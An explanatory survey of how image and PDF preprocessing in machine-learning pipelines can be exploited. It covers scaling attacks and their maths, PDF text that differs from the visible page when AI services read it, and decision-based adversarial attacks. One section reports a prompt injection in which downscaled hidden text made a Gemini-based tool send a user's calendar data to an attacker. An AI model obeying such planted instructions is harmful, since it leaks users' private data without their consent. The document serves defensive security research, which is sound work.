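A camera may store a photograph sideways or upside down and add a tag to its standard EXIF metadata specifying how to turn it upright. If the loading code ignores the tag, a person sees the picture upright but the model receives it in its stored orientation. OSV also reports this fault in vLLM versions 0.11.0 to 0.23.0 and traces it to a missing call to a function that applies the tag.

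The same omission can cause errors without an attacker. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) used neural networks to estimate how cloudy water was from phone photographs. Its pipeline ignored the orientation tag, which caused no inconsistency among the training photographs because they all came from a Samsung phone and had the same orientation. Photographs from a Huawei phone, however, reached the models rotated by 90 degrees relative to the training images. Rotating them to match, without changing the models, reduced the average error from 6.98 to 6.46 turbidity units. By this substitution test, orientation accounted for about 7% of the error, so most of it had another cause.

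Orientation errors can be hard to notice in summary statistics. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a loader that ignored the orientation tag in 28 of 100 test images. On those 28, fixing the bug raised the detection rate at zero false alarms from 96.4% to 100%, a difference of one image. The scores for the other 72 didn't change, which confirmed that the fix had affected only the intended images. Code review and automated tests had missed the bug, and someone noticed it only when looking at the images while preparing figures for publication.

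### PDF files with two readings

A PDF file contains instructions for drawing shapes on a page. To draw a letter, a viewer looks up a character code in a font and paints the matching shape. Text-extraction software instead looks up which Unicode character the code represents, often in a separate table. The table exists so that people can search and copy text set in unusual fonts, but the PDF standard doesn't require it to match the shapes. Many AI services read PDFs by extracting the text, and the user doesn't normally see what was extracted.

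*What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) identifies 25 ways that extracted text can differ from the visible page and groups them into four families. The toy examples below are based on those in the paper.

| Family | The page shows | The extracted text may be |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override: the file declares different text for visible characters | SAFE | FRAUD |
| Hidden text: the page contains text that viewers don't paint | An ordinary report | The report plus an extra claim |
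| Reading order: the file stores the text in a different order from the layout | A B C D E F | A C E B D F |
| Font decoding: the font information is incomplete, so the extractor guesses | ABC | CAB |

Only the hidden-text family adds anything invisible to the page, so a filter that removes hidden text can't stop the others.

Liu and Ming set two conditions for a faithful extractor. Let *V(D)* be the claims a person can see in document *D*, and *Xₑ(D)* the claims in the text that extractor *e* produces. The extractor is *sound* if *Xₑ(D)* contains no important claim that is missing from *V(D)* or contradicts it. It is *complete* if it omits nothing from *V(D)* that would change the result of the user's task. Replacing "SAFE" with "FRAUD" violates soundness, and dropping a line from a contract could violate completeness.

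Each of the 25 differences appeared in at least one of the 16 PDF-processing programs tested first. Ten of these programs could both display a page and extract its text. Adobe Acrobat was the most consistent of the ten, but its extracted text still differed from its display in 9 of the 25 cases. In PDFium, an open-source library, the two differed in 22 cases.

Next, Liu and Ming sent PDFs to seven commercial AI services in March 2026 and asked for summaries or answers to questions. They counted a service as exposed to a difference if the model repeated the false content as fact in at least one of ten attempts, excluding answers that only warned about hidden text. The services were exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25 differences. As a control, they removed the manipulation from each file and ran the tasks 1,260 times, and the false content never appeared.

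Further comparisons give good evidence that the cause was mostly in the pipeline. Nominally the same model, GPT-5.4, was exposed to 21 differences through OpenAI's developer API and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Three Anthropic models of different sizes, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, were exposed to the same 15 when used through one service. These comparisons are imperfect because outsiders can't see everything that differs between two routes, but the pattern is hard to explain by what the models learned.

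The perfect-model test gives the same result for most of the families. If a service passes the model only the extracted word "FRAUD", no language model can recover "SAFE" from it. Hidden text is a partial exception, because the model also receives the visible text and may detect that a paragraph doesn't belong. The attacker could also hide an instruction instead of a false claim. Whether the model follows it is a separate question about the model, which Liu and Ming don't study.

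Most of these differences are not bugs. Liu and Ming say the separation between drawing a page and extracting its text is not a defect in the PDF standard, which predates language models and uses the separation to support accessibility and search. The weakness arises when a service treats the extracted text as if it were the page. The service's operator is therefore in the best position to fix it, even if every library the service uses follows the standard.

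One fix is to convert each page to an image and have the model read that. Google's Gemini 3 web chat seemed to do this for short files. None of the 25 differences worked on it in a one-page document, and the protection held at 40 and 80 pages. But when Liu and Ming put the same material at the end of a 120-page document, 21 of the 25 worked, apparently because the service had switched to extracting text. They suggest cost as a likely reason for the switch. The user received no sign of it.

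Liu and Ming also built a scanner that looks for suspicious structures in a PDF before a model reads it. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for drawing the pages and reading them with text-recognition software. However, it found incomplete font information in 6.8% of 4,722 ordinary academic papers, so blocking every flagged file would reject many harmless ones.

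### Different software in training and deployment

Even two decoders that work properly can produce slightly different pixels from the same JPEG. Decoders use the inverse discrete cosine transform to turn stored frequencies back into brightness values. Some libraries use a faster, slightly lower-quality version of it, and small numerical errors vary between implementations. Resizing methods and colour conversions differ too. A company may train a model with one library on its servers and then deploy it on a phone or specialised chip that uses another.

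*SysNoise* (2023) measured the effect of such changes on more than 20 models. For image classification, the researchers trained each model with one fixed pipeline, then tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing one step of the pipeline at a time. They tried four decoders, 11 resizing methods, and converting images to another colour format and back. They also varied how the model did some calculations, such as the numerical precision it used, and then combined the changes.

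The table gives accuracy in per cent and losses in percentage points. MCUNet is a tiny model for devices with very little memory.

| Model | Accuracy with training pipeline | Average loss, other decoders | Average loss, other resizers | Loss, worst resizer | Loss, all changes combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 63.40 | 0.41 | 4.02 | 9.31 | 9.97 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 1.69 | 3.95 |
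| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.93 | 2.32 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.27 | 3.59 |

The combined loss leaves ResNet-50 less accurate than the smaller ResNet-34 was with the pipeline used to train it. But preprocessing accounts for only part of this loss. For example, a different rounding rule in one of ResNet-50's internal layers lowered accuracy by 1.24 points on its own, more than changing the decoder or resizer did on average.

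Larger models usually lost less performance than smaller ones in the same family. The effect also depended on the task. Changing the decoder lowered a ResNet-50 object detector's standard detection score by only 0.02 points, while changing the resizer lowered it by 1.12 on average.

### Should a model tolerate these differences?

There are good reasons to expect a model to tolerate a change of decoder. Two correctly working decoders produce almost identical-looking versions of a photograph, so under the perfect-model test a changed label is a model weakness. Developers also can't always match the training pipeline, because hardware makers build in their own decoders and one model may have to run on many devices.

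Models can learn this tolerance with little loss of accuracy. *SysNoise* tests *mix training*, which picks a decoder or resizing method at random for each training step. A ResNet-50 trained with one decoder scored between 75.3% and 76.4%, depending on the decoder used in testing. With mix training, it scored between 76.4% and 76.5%. For resizing, mix training raised the average across six methods from 74.5% to 76.2%, but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on the method used in ordinary training.

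General robustness methods didn't solve the problem, which is one argument against treating it as a model weakness. Adversarial training made the accuracy losses larger for 80% of the changes tested. With a method that adapts the model to new data during use, changing the decoder lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by an average of 4.81 points, up from 0.98 without it. Mix training worked because the researchers knew which pipeline differences to include. A developer who knows those differences could often match the training and deployment pipelines instead, which usually gave the best accuracy in *SysNoise*.

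Training a model to tolerate decoding and parsing errors can also be the wrong goal. A model that ignores orientation can't tell a 6 from a 9, so it's better to correct the photograph's orientation. Training also can't restore information missing from the model's input, such as transparency values that a loader discarded or a word that an extractor replaced.

It therefore seems reasonable to expect a model to cope when the pipelines deliver the same content with small variations, but not when they deliver different content. Resizing can do either. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained with a smoother method dropped from 76.6% to 72.2% when the test used nearest-neighbour resizing, and mix training brought it back to 75.9%. The model had learned to handle the rougher images that nearest-neighbour resizing makes from ordinary photographs. That wouldn't help against an image-scaling attack, which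 makes resizing produce an image with different content.

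## Why can resizing an image fool even an accurate classifier?

In an image-scaling attack, resizing an image reveals a different picture hidden inside it, which the classifier can then label as accurately as usual. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) hid each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, at 299×299 pixels, inside another at 2000×2000. The software then shrank each combined picture to 299×299 for the classifier Inception V3. Its top answer matched the hidden photograph 86.6% of the time and the visible one 0.2% of the time. It was right on 86.9% of untouched photographs, so the attack barely affected its ability to recognize the image it received.

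### Downscaling as weighted sampling

Each pixel in a reduced image is a weighted average of some of the pixels in the original. Scaling methods differ in which pixels they include and how much weight they give each one. Nearest-neighbour scaling gives all the weight to a single pixel.

Suppose this method reduces a 672×672 image to 224×224. It keeps one pixel from each 3×3 block, or 50,176 of the original 451,584. An attacker who sets the values of those pixels controls the entire result. The other pixels don't affect it, so the attacker can leave them unchanged, and anyone who opens the file can still see the original picture.

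Quiring and colleagues describe all the common methods with one formula. For a single row of pixels that shrinks by a factor of β, the value of output pixel *p* is

d(p) = Σ w(βp − u) · s(u), summed over the source pixels u.

Here s(u) is the value of source pixel *u*, and *w* is the *kernel*, a function that sets a pixel's weight by its distance from the point βp. The kernel's width, σ, is the number of neighbouring pixels it covers. The kernel moves β source pixels along the row for each new output pixel, so if β is larger than σ, it skips some source pixels. In two dimensions, the share of source pixels that can affect the result is at most (σ/β)².

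Bilinear scaling, a common default, has a kernel width of 2 in OpenCV and TensorFlow, and bicubic scaling has a width of 4. These widths stay the same however much the image shrinks. So when an image shrinks tenfold in each direction, nearest-neighbour scaling uses 1% of its pixels, bilinear at most 4% and bicubic at most 16%.

The pixels inside the kernel aren't weighted equally either. When a standard bicubic kernel shrinks a row by a factor of 4, the four pixels it covers get weights of −0.0625, 0.5625, 0.5625 and −0.0625, so the middle two almost entirely determine the result.

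Some image sizes make the attack even easier. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, point out that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour scaling whenever the scaling factor is an odd whole number. At a factor of 3, for example, the centre of each output pixel falls exactly on a source pixel, and bilinear scaling gives that pixel all the weight. The attacker can usually set the factor by choosing the size of the uploaded image.

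### Aliasing

The same problem occurs in ordinary photographs, where shrinking a picture of a striped shirt can produce broad bands that the shirt doesn't have. Engineers call this *aliasing*. It happens when a pattern is too fine for the new resolution and the remaining samples form a different, coarser pattern. According to the Nyquist–Shannon theorem, samples can represent a signal faithfully only if there are at least two for each cycle of its finest pattern.

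A row of nine pixels with the values 200, 0, 200, 200, 0, 200, 200, 0, 200 looks mid-grey from a distance, since the average is about 133. Software that shrinks the row by keeping the middle pixel of every three gets 0, 0, 0, which is black. Quiring and colleagues describe image-scaling attacks as targeted aliasing, because the attacker designs a fine pattern that matches the spacing of the samples.

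*Anti-aliasing* smooths an image before or during sampling, so that patterns too fine for the new size blur into their average. With simple averaging, the nine pixels become 133, 133, 133. Anti-aliasing is standard advice in image processing. *Resampling*, a chapter of an online text on computational photography, treats discarding pixels as the wrong way to shrink an image even when there is no attack.

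### Finding the smallest change

An attacker starts with a source image *S*, which people should see, and a smaller target image *T*, which the model should receive. The task is to find the smallest change Δ that makes *S* shrink to something close to *T*:

minimize ‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first expression is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels, which keeps the altered image close to the source. The second limits the error in each pixel of the reduced image to ε. Every pixel must also stay within the normal range, such as 0 to 255, and no part of the problem involves the classifier.

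A single output pixel shows how the scaling method affects the size of Δ. Suppose an image shrinks by a factor of 4, and the attacker wants a 4×4 block of source pixels, all with the value 200, to become one pixel with the value 40. The block's weighted average has to fall by 160. If **w** is the list of weights, the smallest change that achieves this has an ℓ2 norm of 160/‖**w**‖.

- Nearest-neighbour scaling puts a weight of 1 on one pixel, so the norm is 160. The attacker darkens one pixel in 16.
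- Bilinear scaling puts a weight of ¼ on each of the four central pixels, so ‖**w**‖ is ½ and the norm is 320. The attacker darkens four pixels in 16.
- Averaging the whole block puts a weight of 1/16 on every pixel, so ‖**w**‖ is ¼ and the norm is 640. The attacker has to darken all 16, which replaces the source picture with the target.

Common libraries shrink an image in one direction and then the other, which amounts to multiplying it by one fixed matrix on the left and another on the right. The attacker can therefore solve for a whole image by working backwards through the two steps, one column or row at a time. In the 672×672 example, a problem with 451,584 unknowns per colour channel becomes 896 problems with 672 unknowns each. The attacker can easily recover the matrices from any scaler they can run. If they scale an image that is white along its diagonal and black elsewhere, the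 output's pixel values give the weights.

Lohn used a short program instead of an optimizer. For each pixel of the small picture, the program copied its value into the four source pixels that bilinear scaling would read. In one example, a 3744×6660 photograph of a sloth became a shark when scaled to 299×299, though the program overwrote only about 1.4% of the photograph's pixels. Lohn then added a boat that appeared at 224×224, the input size of another classifier, VGG16. The same file then showed a sloth to a person, a shark to the first model and a boat to VGG16.

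### The attack on commercial services

Xiao, Chen and colleagues introduced the attack in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019), though Xiao had first described it in a 2017 preprint. Their main example was a 672×224 picture of sheep that became a picture of a wolf when scaled down to 224×224. The attack worked on classifiers built with Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, using each framework's default scaling method.

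Xiao and colleagues then attacked image-recognition services run by Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent, which didn't disclose how they resized uploads. They considered 100 input sizes, two libraries and three scaling methods, which gave only 600 combinations. In each test image they hid four small pictures (a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat), each of which would appear only under one particular combination. If a service returned the label "zebra", they knew which settings it was probably using. Testing four combinations per image reduced the search to 150 queries, which took a few minutes.

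| Service | Inferred input size | Inferred method |
|---|---|---|
| Azure | 227×227 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Baidu | 256×256 | OpenCV bicubic |
| Aliyun | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear |
| Tencent | 224×224 | OpenCV bilinear |

For a larger test, Xiao and colleagues hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled them all as a sheep or goat with their highest confidence. Azure tagged more than 60% of the images "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began work on a fix, while Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions.

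The attack needs a source image much larger than the target, and colours that aren't too far apart. If the source is pure white and the target black, for example, the altered pixels show up as a grid of dark dots. Cropping or filtering the image before resizing can also spoil the hidden picture, unless the attacker knows about these steps and allows for them.

Xiao and colleagues suggest that the attack could also deceive people who aren't using machine learning. For example, a scanned contract could show different terms to two people whose browsers scale it differently. They also suggest that an attacker could add images to a public training set that look like sheep and are labelled as sheep, but turn into wolves when resized for the model.

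### Which scaling methods resist the attack?

Xiao and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the reduced image was close enough to the target and the classifier accepted it. They didn't report asking people whether they noticed anything odd in the full-size picture. Quiring and colleagues tested both the reduced image and the full-size picture, which changed the assessment of one of the main libraries.

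They made attack images from 600 photographs, with scaling factors between 2 and 10, and gave the reduced versions to the classifier VGG19. VGG19 assigned almost all of them to the target class, whichever library did the scaling. The lowest success rate was 87%, for bilinear scaling in Pillow. But when 36 people looked at full-size attack images, they always spotted the hidden picture in those made for Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods. They missed it in most of the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow when the scaling factor was above 5.

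The difference comes from the width of the kernel. Pillow widens it in proportion to the scaling factor, so that it never jumps over any pixels:

| Method | Width in OpenCV | Width in TensorFlow | Width in Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Area | β | β | β |

Area scaling takes the plain average of each block, as in the last case of the 4×4 example. Quiring and colleagues judged only this method safe in all three libraries. Nearest-neighbour scaling was unsafe in all of them, including Pillow.

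They also designed attacks for the safer scaling methods. Against Pillow, they let the optimizer change two pixels freely in each window and the rest by no more than 10 levels, to keep the hidden picture faint. This worked on none of 120 images with bilinear scaling and on one with bicubic, where the target was still plainly visible. Against area scaling, they set pixels to pure black or white so that they could change as few as possible. In the 4×4 example, the attacker would still have to alter 13 of the 16 pixels. On real photographs, the attack usually changed about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%. VGG19 always gave the target class, but people could always see the target too, even when the source picture already resembled it.

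These results are strong evidence about attacks that replace one photograph with another. Against these attacks, a safe scaling method forces the attacker to show people the same picture that the model receives, but it doesn't make the classifier more resistant to that picture.

### Repair and detection

Changing one setting is often enough to turn on anti-aliasing. When Lohn did this in TensorFlow, Inception's rate of recognizing the hidden photographs fell from 86.6% to 0.3%, about what guessing would achieve, while it recognized the visible ones 82.1% of the time. However, accuracy on untouched photographs dropped from 86.9% to 85.0%, probably because anti-aliasing blurs the image slightly, and resizing very large images could take orders of magnitude longer.

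Smoothing leaves faint traces of the hidden picture, which can still cause some errors. Quiring and colleagues propose two filters that clean the pixels the scaler will use. The *median filter* replaces each of these pixels with the median of the window around it, leaving out any others that the scaler will use. An attacker has to change about half of the pixels in the window to control the median. With this filter, VGG19 gave its original answer for at least 99.6% of attack images and about 99% of harmless ones. The *random filter* is faster. It copies a randomly chosen neighbour instead, and recovered between 88% and 98% of the original answers, depending on the library and method.

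Attacks designed to get around the two filters did not succeed until their changes to the image were visible. But those attacks exploited only the scaling step, whereas a later attack by Gao and colleagues also exploited the classifier.

A filter stops an attack without revealing that anyone attempted one, which someone who publishes an image collection may want to know. The hidden pixels are evenly spaced, so they produce sharp peaks in the image's frequency spectrum at positions a defender can calculate in advance. In tests by Quiring, Müller and Rieck, looking for these peaks detected every attack that replaced the whole picture and 90% of those that changed only a small area, but an attacker who knew about the test could evade it. Comparing the sampled pixels with their cleaned-up neighbours detected only about three in four of the small changes but was harder for such an attacker to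 evade. The researchers recommend using both tests.

### Library defaults then and now

In 2020, Lohn listed OpenCV and TensorFlow as vulnerable by default. PyTorch was less exposed because it resized images with Pillow. The documentation shows how little has changed:

| Software | Earlier default | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Bilinear, fixed kernel | Same |
| TensorFlow | Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | Same |
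| PyTorch, Pillow images | Bilinear, anti-aliased | Same |
| PyTorch, tensors | Bilinear, no anti-aliasing | Anti-aliased since version 0.17 of its vision library |

PyTorch's *Resize* says the change makes results consistent between tensors (PyTorch's own format for arrays of numbers) and Pillow images, and doesn't mention security. Pillow's release notes for version 2.7.0 present its wider kernels as a quality improvement rather than a security fix, and describe its earlier bilinear and bicubic methods as close to nearest-neighbour in quality when shrinking images.

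TensorFlow makes anti-aliasing optional when resizing images, except in area scaling, which always includes it, according to its *tf.image.resize* documentation. Keras 3, a library for building neural networks, also makes it optional and leaves it off by default, according to R Documentation's *Resize images to size using the specified interpolation method*. OpenCV defaults to bilinear scaling, although its guide to resizing recommends area scaling for shrinking images because it avoids aliasing.

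Developers can choose a method other than the default, so the default doesn't determine what a particular product does. PyTorch's recipe for ResNet-50 is a poor target with its current settings, but the same model would be an easy one behind OpenCV's default scaler. Switching an existing product to a safer method can also reduce accuracy, in addition to the extra time and blur. *SysNoise* found that a model can lose accuracy when its resizer differs from the one used in training.

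### Is a vulnerable scaler a bug?

Xiao and colleagues say they exploit a "weakness of scaling algorithms", which they distinguish from vulnerabilities in code. The scaler also has a weakness but no bug under the specification test. TensorFlow's documentation, for example, describes anti-aliasing as optional.

An algorithm that gives rough results when shrinking images isn't necessarily a faulty implementation. The fixed kernel is suitable for enlarging images, where anti-aliasing has no effect. One could object that a scaler is supposed to produce a smaller version of the same picture, and that turning a sheep into a wolf violates that purpose whatever the documentation says. Pillow and PyTorch did treat poor downscaling as something to correct, but they did so to improve everyone's photographs.

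This is easier to call a bug in the system that uses the scaler than in the scaler itself. Suppose a website's developers promise to screen the pictures that visitors will see, and they shrink uploads with OpenCV's default method before checking them. The scaler meets its specification, but the screening system doesn't meet its own, because it checks a different picture from the one visitors see. The site's developers then have a bug to fix, even though OpenCV's maintainers may not.

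### Hidden instructions for an AI assistant

The hidden picture can also contain text. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* described how the security company Trail of Bits used image scaling for prompt injection against products based on Google's Gemini models. The main demonstration involved the Gemini CLI, a command-line tool for using Gemini. The researchers had connected it to Zapier, which can operate other applications, such as calendars and email.

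A user gave the program an image that looked harmless. The software shrank it, which revealed written instructions, and the model followed them, using Zapier to send data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address. The user never saw the smaller image or a request for permission.

To make the text appear, Trail of Bits chose a picture with large dark areas and slightly brightened the pixels that bicubic scaling weights most heavily. When the image shrank, the background turned red, while the letters stayed black and became readable. The researchers first identified how each product resized images by submitting checkerboards, concentric circles and slanted edges and examining the distortions. Image-scaling attacks also worked on Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Trail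 of Bits gives no success rates, so the demonstration shows that the attack was possible on these products but not how reliable it was.

The calendar theft depended on three separate conditions:

- **The resizer revealed text.** This is the same pipeline weakness as in the attacks on classifiers.
- **The model obeyed the text.** The pipeline delivered readable instructions, and the model treated them as something to carry out. The same words in plain view might have worked too, although the user would have had a chance to notice them.
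- **The tool acted without asking.** The default configuration for Zapier's connection marked it as trusted, so the Gemini CLI approved every action automatically. This was a setting in the surrounding application, neither part of the resizer nor something the model had learned.

It isn't obvious that obeying the text was a model weakness. The image came from the user, and people do upload screenshots of instructions that they want an assistant to follow. A careful model might still refuse to send private data to a stranger when the only instruction to do so is text in an image. But the model couldn't tell that the user had never seen the text, which appeared only after the image was resized.

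Each remedy addresses a different condition:

| Remedy | Resizer reveals text | Model obeys text | Tool acts without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject large images instead of shrinking them | Prevents it | No effect | No effect |
| Use area scaling or anti-aliasing | Makes the text hard to hide | No effect | No effect |
| Show the user the reduced image | Lets the user notice | No effect | No effect |
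| Train the model to ignore instructions in images | No effect | Makes it less likely | No effect |
| Require confirmation for sensitive actions | No effect | No effect | Prevents it |

Trail of Bits recommends avoiding downscaling and limiting the dimensions of uploads. A limit helps even if the software still has to shrink some images, because it caps the scaling factor. At a factor of exactly 2, ordinary bilinear scaling gives equal weight to all four pixels in each block, as area scaling does. Without a limit, an attacker can upload an image large enough to be shrunk by a factor of 10.

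If a product resizes images, Trail of Bits recommends that it show users the resized version, including in command-line tools and APIs. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the original at full resolution. A preview helps only if someone looks at it, so it offers little protection when a program processes thousands of images unattended.

Quiring and colleagues recommend switching to area scaling, whereas Trail of Bits warns against relying on whichever algorithm seems least vulnerable. They may disagree partly because they studied different targets. Quiring and colleagues tested whether people could recognize a second photograph, while a prompt injection needs only a few legible words in a dark corner. Even so, area scaling ensures that each pixel the model receives is the average of a block that the user can see. An attacker could write in very faint letters, hoping that the model reads them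 and the user doesn't, but that attack would not depend on the resizer.

Trail of Bits considers the strongest defence to be requiring the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. This would have interrupted the calendar theft even if the resizer was vulnerable and the model followed the instructions in the image. It also covers instructions that arrive by other routes, such as a web page. It would not protect the image classifiers that Xiao and colleagues attacked, because the wrong label is the harm and there is no later action to confirm. For those systems, the problem should be fixed in the resizing step.

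## What happens when an attack uses the preprocessing and the classifier together?

An image-scaling attack swaps the picture before it reaches the classifier, while an ordinary adversarial example leaves the picture recognizable and changes only the classifier's label. The adversarial example still has to pass through the resizer, which can make the attack much harder or much easier.

### Queries spent on discarded pixels

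Sitawarin and colleagues studied *decision-based* attacks, in which the attacker submits images and sees only the resulting labels. These attacks usually start from an image that the classifier gets wrong and move it towards the original photograph, staying close to the *decision boundary*, where the label changes. HopSkipJump, one of the strongest, adds small random patterns to the current image and submits each version. It then flips the sign of the patterns that gave the right label and averages them with the rest to estimate which direction leads away from that label.

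A resizer spoils this estimate. Nearest-neighbour scaling from 1024×1024 to 224×224 pixels keeps 50,176 of 1,048,576 pixels, or 4.8%. The other 95.2% of each random pattern still enters the average, so the attacker makes many changes to the image that have no effect on the label.

If a change is spread evenly over the image, only 4.8% of its squared norm falls on pixels that the resizer keeps. To have the same effect on the classifier as a change confined to those pixels, its norm must be about 4.6 times as large (√(1/0.048)).

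Sitawarin and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 classifier using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and 5,000 queries for each. HopSkipJump needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.6 without a preprocessor and 16.5 with the resizer, which is 4.6 times as much. Their headline figure of 28.5 comes from the same attack with its default settings, so part of the increase from 3.6 to 28.5 reflects poor tuning.

With QEBA, another decision-based attack, the change to the input stopped shrinking after about 10,000 queries. At that point the change was still much larger than an attacker who knew the preprocessor would need.

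### Identifying the preprocessor

An attacker can learn which preprocessor a service uses by guessing and checking. Sitawarin and colleagues begin with two images that get different labels. They repeatedly mix the two, keeping a pair with different labels each time, until, after about 40 queries, the images differ in one pixel by a single brightness level. The pair is then so close to the decision boundary that almost any further change that reaches the classifier will probably give both images the same label.

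Suppose the attacker guesses that the service crops a 256-pixel square image to its central 224-pixel square. They scramble the margins of both images and submit them again. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same input as before, so neither label changes. If the service uses the whole picture, at least one label will probably change.

Even if the labels don't change, the guess may be wrong, because a service that crops more tightly would also discard those margins. The attacker can keep guessing smaller crops until a label changes, and a binary search makes this quick.

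Sitawarin and colleagues tested the method on models hosted by Hugging Face, whose published settings let them check the answers:

| What the attacker has to identify | Average number of queries |
|---|---|
| Resizing to one of seven common sizes | 49 |
| Size of a central crop | 52 |
| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |
| Resizing to any size from 200 to 800 pixels | 632 |

The last figure varied widely, with a standard deviation of 543. But an attacker has to do this work only once and can then use the answer for every image sent to the same service.

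Hiding the preprocessor can also fail when the attacker prepares the whole attack offline. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines Magika, a classifier that reads only selected bytes of a file. Changing which bytes it read made attacks built on a single substitute model much less successful, but attackers who trained several substitutes raised their success rate above 90%.

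### Carrying a change back to the full-size image

An attacker who knows the resizer can bypass it by submitting images at the model's own input size. An ordinary attack then works as it would on the model alone. The attacker must still turn the small adversarial image into a full-size one.

Resizing is linear, so a matrix *M* can represent it, with one row of weights for each output pixel. Let *x* be the original photograph, *xₘ = Mx* its reduced version and *x′ₘ* the small adversarial image. The attacker needs a change δ to the full-size photograph such that

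M(x + δ) = x′ₘ, or equivalently Mδ = x′ₘ − xₘ.

There are more source pixels than output pixels, so many changes satisfy this equation. The one with the smallest ℓ2 norm is

δ = M⁺(x′ₘ − xₘ), where M⁺ = Mᵀ(MMᵀ)⁻¹.

*M⁺* is the *pseudo-inverse* of *M*, and this expression for it holds when the rows of *M* are independent. Multiplying δ by *M* gives x′ₘ − xₘ, as required. Any other solution equals δ plus some *n* for which *Mn* = 0, meaning a change that the resizer discards completely. Such an *n* is at right angles to every row of *M*, while δ is a combination of those rows, so Pythagoras's theorem gives

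‖δ + n‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖n‖².

Adding *n* can only make the change larger, so the best full-size image is x + M⁺(x′ₘ − xₘ). Some of its pixel values may fall outside the normal range or between whole brightness levels, so the attacker may need to make small corrections.

Suppose a resizer turns nine pixels into one, and the attacker wants to raise that output pixel by 0.3.

- If the resizer copies one of the nine pixels, *M* is a row with a single 1 and eight zeros. *M⁺* is the same list written as a column. The attacker raises one pixel by 0.3, and the norm of the change is 0.3.
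- If the resizer averages all nine, every entry of *M* is 1/9 and *MMᵀ* is also 1/9, so every entry of *M⁺* is 1. The attacker raises all nine pixels by 0.3, and the norm is √(9 × 0.3²) = 0.9.

The table shows how much of HopSkipJump's strength Sitawarin and colleagues recovered. Each number is the average ℓ2 change to the raw image with the best settings they found, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

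| Preprocessor | Attacker ignores it | Attacker accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Nearest-neighbour, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Bicubic, 1024 to 224 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Bilinear, 1024 to 224 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Rounding to 16 levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Bilinear scaling leaves the informed attacker with a larger change than nearest-neighbour scaling because it averages several pixels, as in the toy example.

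Rounding and JPEG compression need a different method because their outputs can take only certain values, and an ordinary attack would keep producing values outside that set. The attacker instead applies the preprocessor to each random test image before submitting it, so the estimate uses only the parts of each pattern that survive preprocessing. With JPEG, the informed attacker needed a smaller change than against the classifier alone, perhaps because compression had already moved some photographs closer to the decision boundary.

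Attacks recovered less of their effectiveness against complicated pipelines. One pipeline resized the image, cropped it and rounded it to the usual 256 levels. To make the classifier give a chosen wrong label, an attacker who ignored these steps had to change the image by 122.4 on average, compared with 97.9 for an attacker who accounted for them. Even so, knowing the preprocessor usually mattered more than having the best attack algorithm. Against nearest-neighbour scaling, the weakest informed attack needed a change of 5.8, about a third of what the best uninformed attack needed.

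### Does resizing help the attacker?

Sitawarin and colleagues' results suggest that an informed attacker neither gains nor loses much from a nearest-neighbour resizer, while Gao and colleagues found that such an attacker gains a large advantage. The results are compatible because the papers measure the size of a change differently.

Gao and colleagues divide the ℓ2 norm by the scaling factor, which is 3 when a 672-pixel image shrinks to 224, because the same average change per pixel produces a larger norm in a larger image. In the toy example, changing one pixel in nine under sampling gives a scaled norm of 0.3/3 = 0.1. Changing all nine under averaging gives 0.9/3 = 0.3, the same as altering the model's input directly. By this measure, only sampling helps the attacker, reducing the change needed to a third.

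Applying the same correction to Sitawarin and colleagues' results for nearest-neighbour scaling, where the factor is about 4.6, gives:

| Attack | Raw ℓ2 change | Scaled ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|
| On the model alone | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| On the system, ignoring the resizer | 16.5 | 3.6 |
| On the system, accounting for the resizer | 3.7 | 0.8 |

Depending on the measure, the resizer either makes the attack harder for the uninformed attacker or easier for the informed one. The gap between the two attackers is the same under both measures. Neither norm directly measures what a person would notice, and a change concentrated on a few pixels may be easier to see than its scaled norm suggests.

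Gao and colleagues measured the informed attacker's advantage on 672×672 ImageNet photographs, with OpenCV's bilinear scaling in front of a ResNet-50. They modified HopSkipJump to draw its random patterns at the model's input size and then project them back to full size. Computing the best full-size pattern each time would be slow, so they used a faster approximation. For a linear resizer, this amounts to multiplying the small pattern by *Mᵀ*, which puts the changes on the pixels that the resizer weights most heavily. On 50 images, the approximation was nearly as effective as a more exact calculation.

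The table shows the attack success rate with a scaled ℓ2 limit of 1.0:

| Attack | 10,000 queries | 15,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the model alone | 33% | 45% | 53% |
| On the system, without the scaling-aware patterns | 36% | 50% | 60% |
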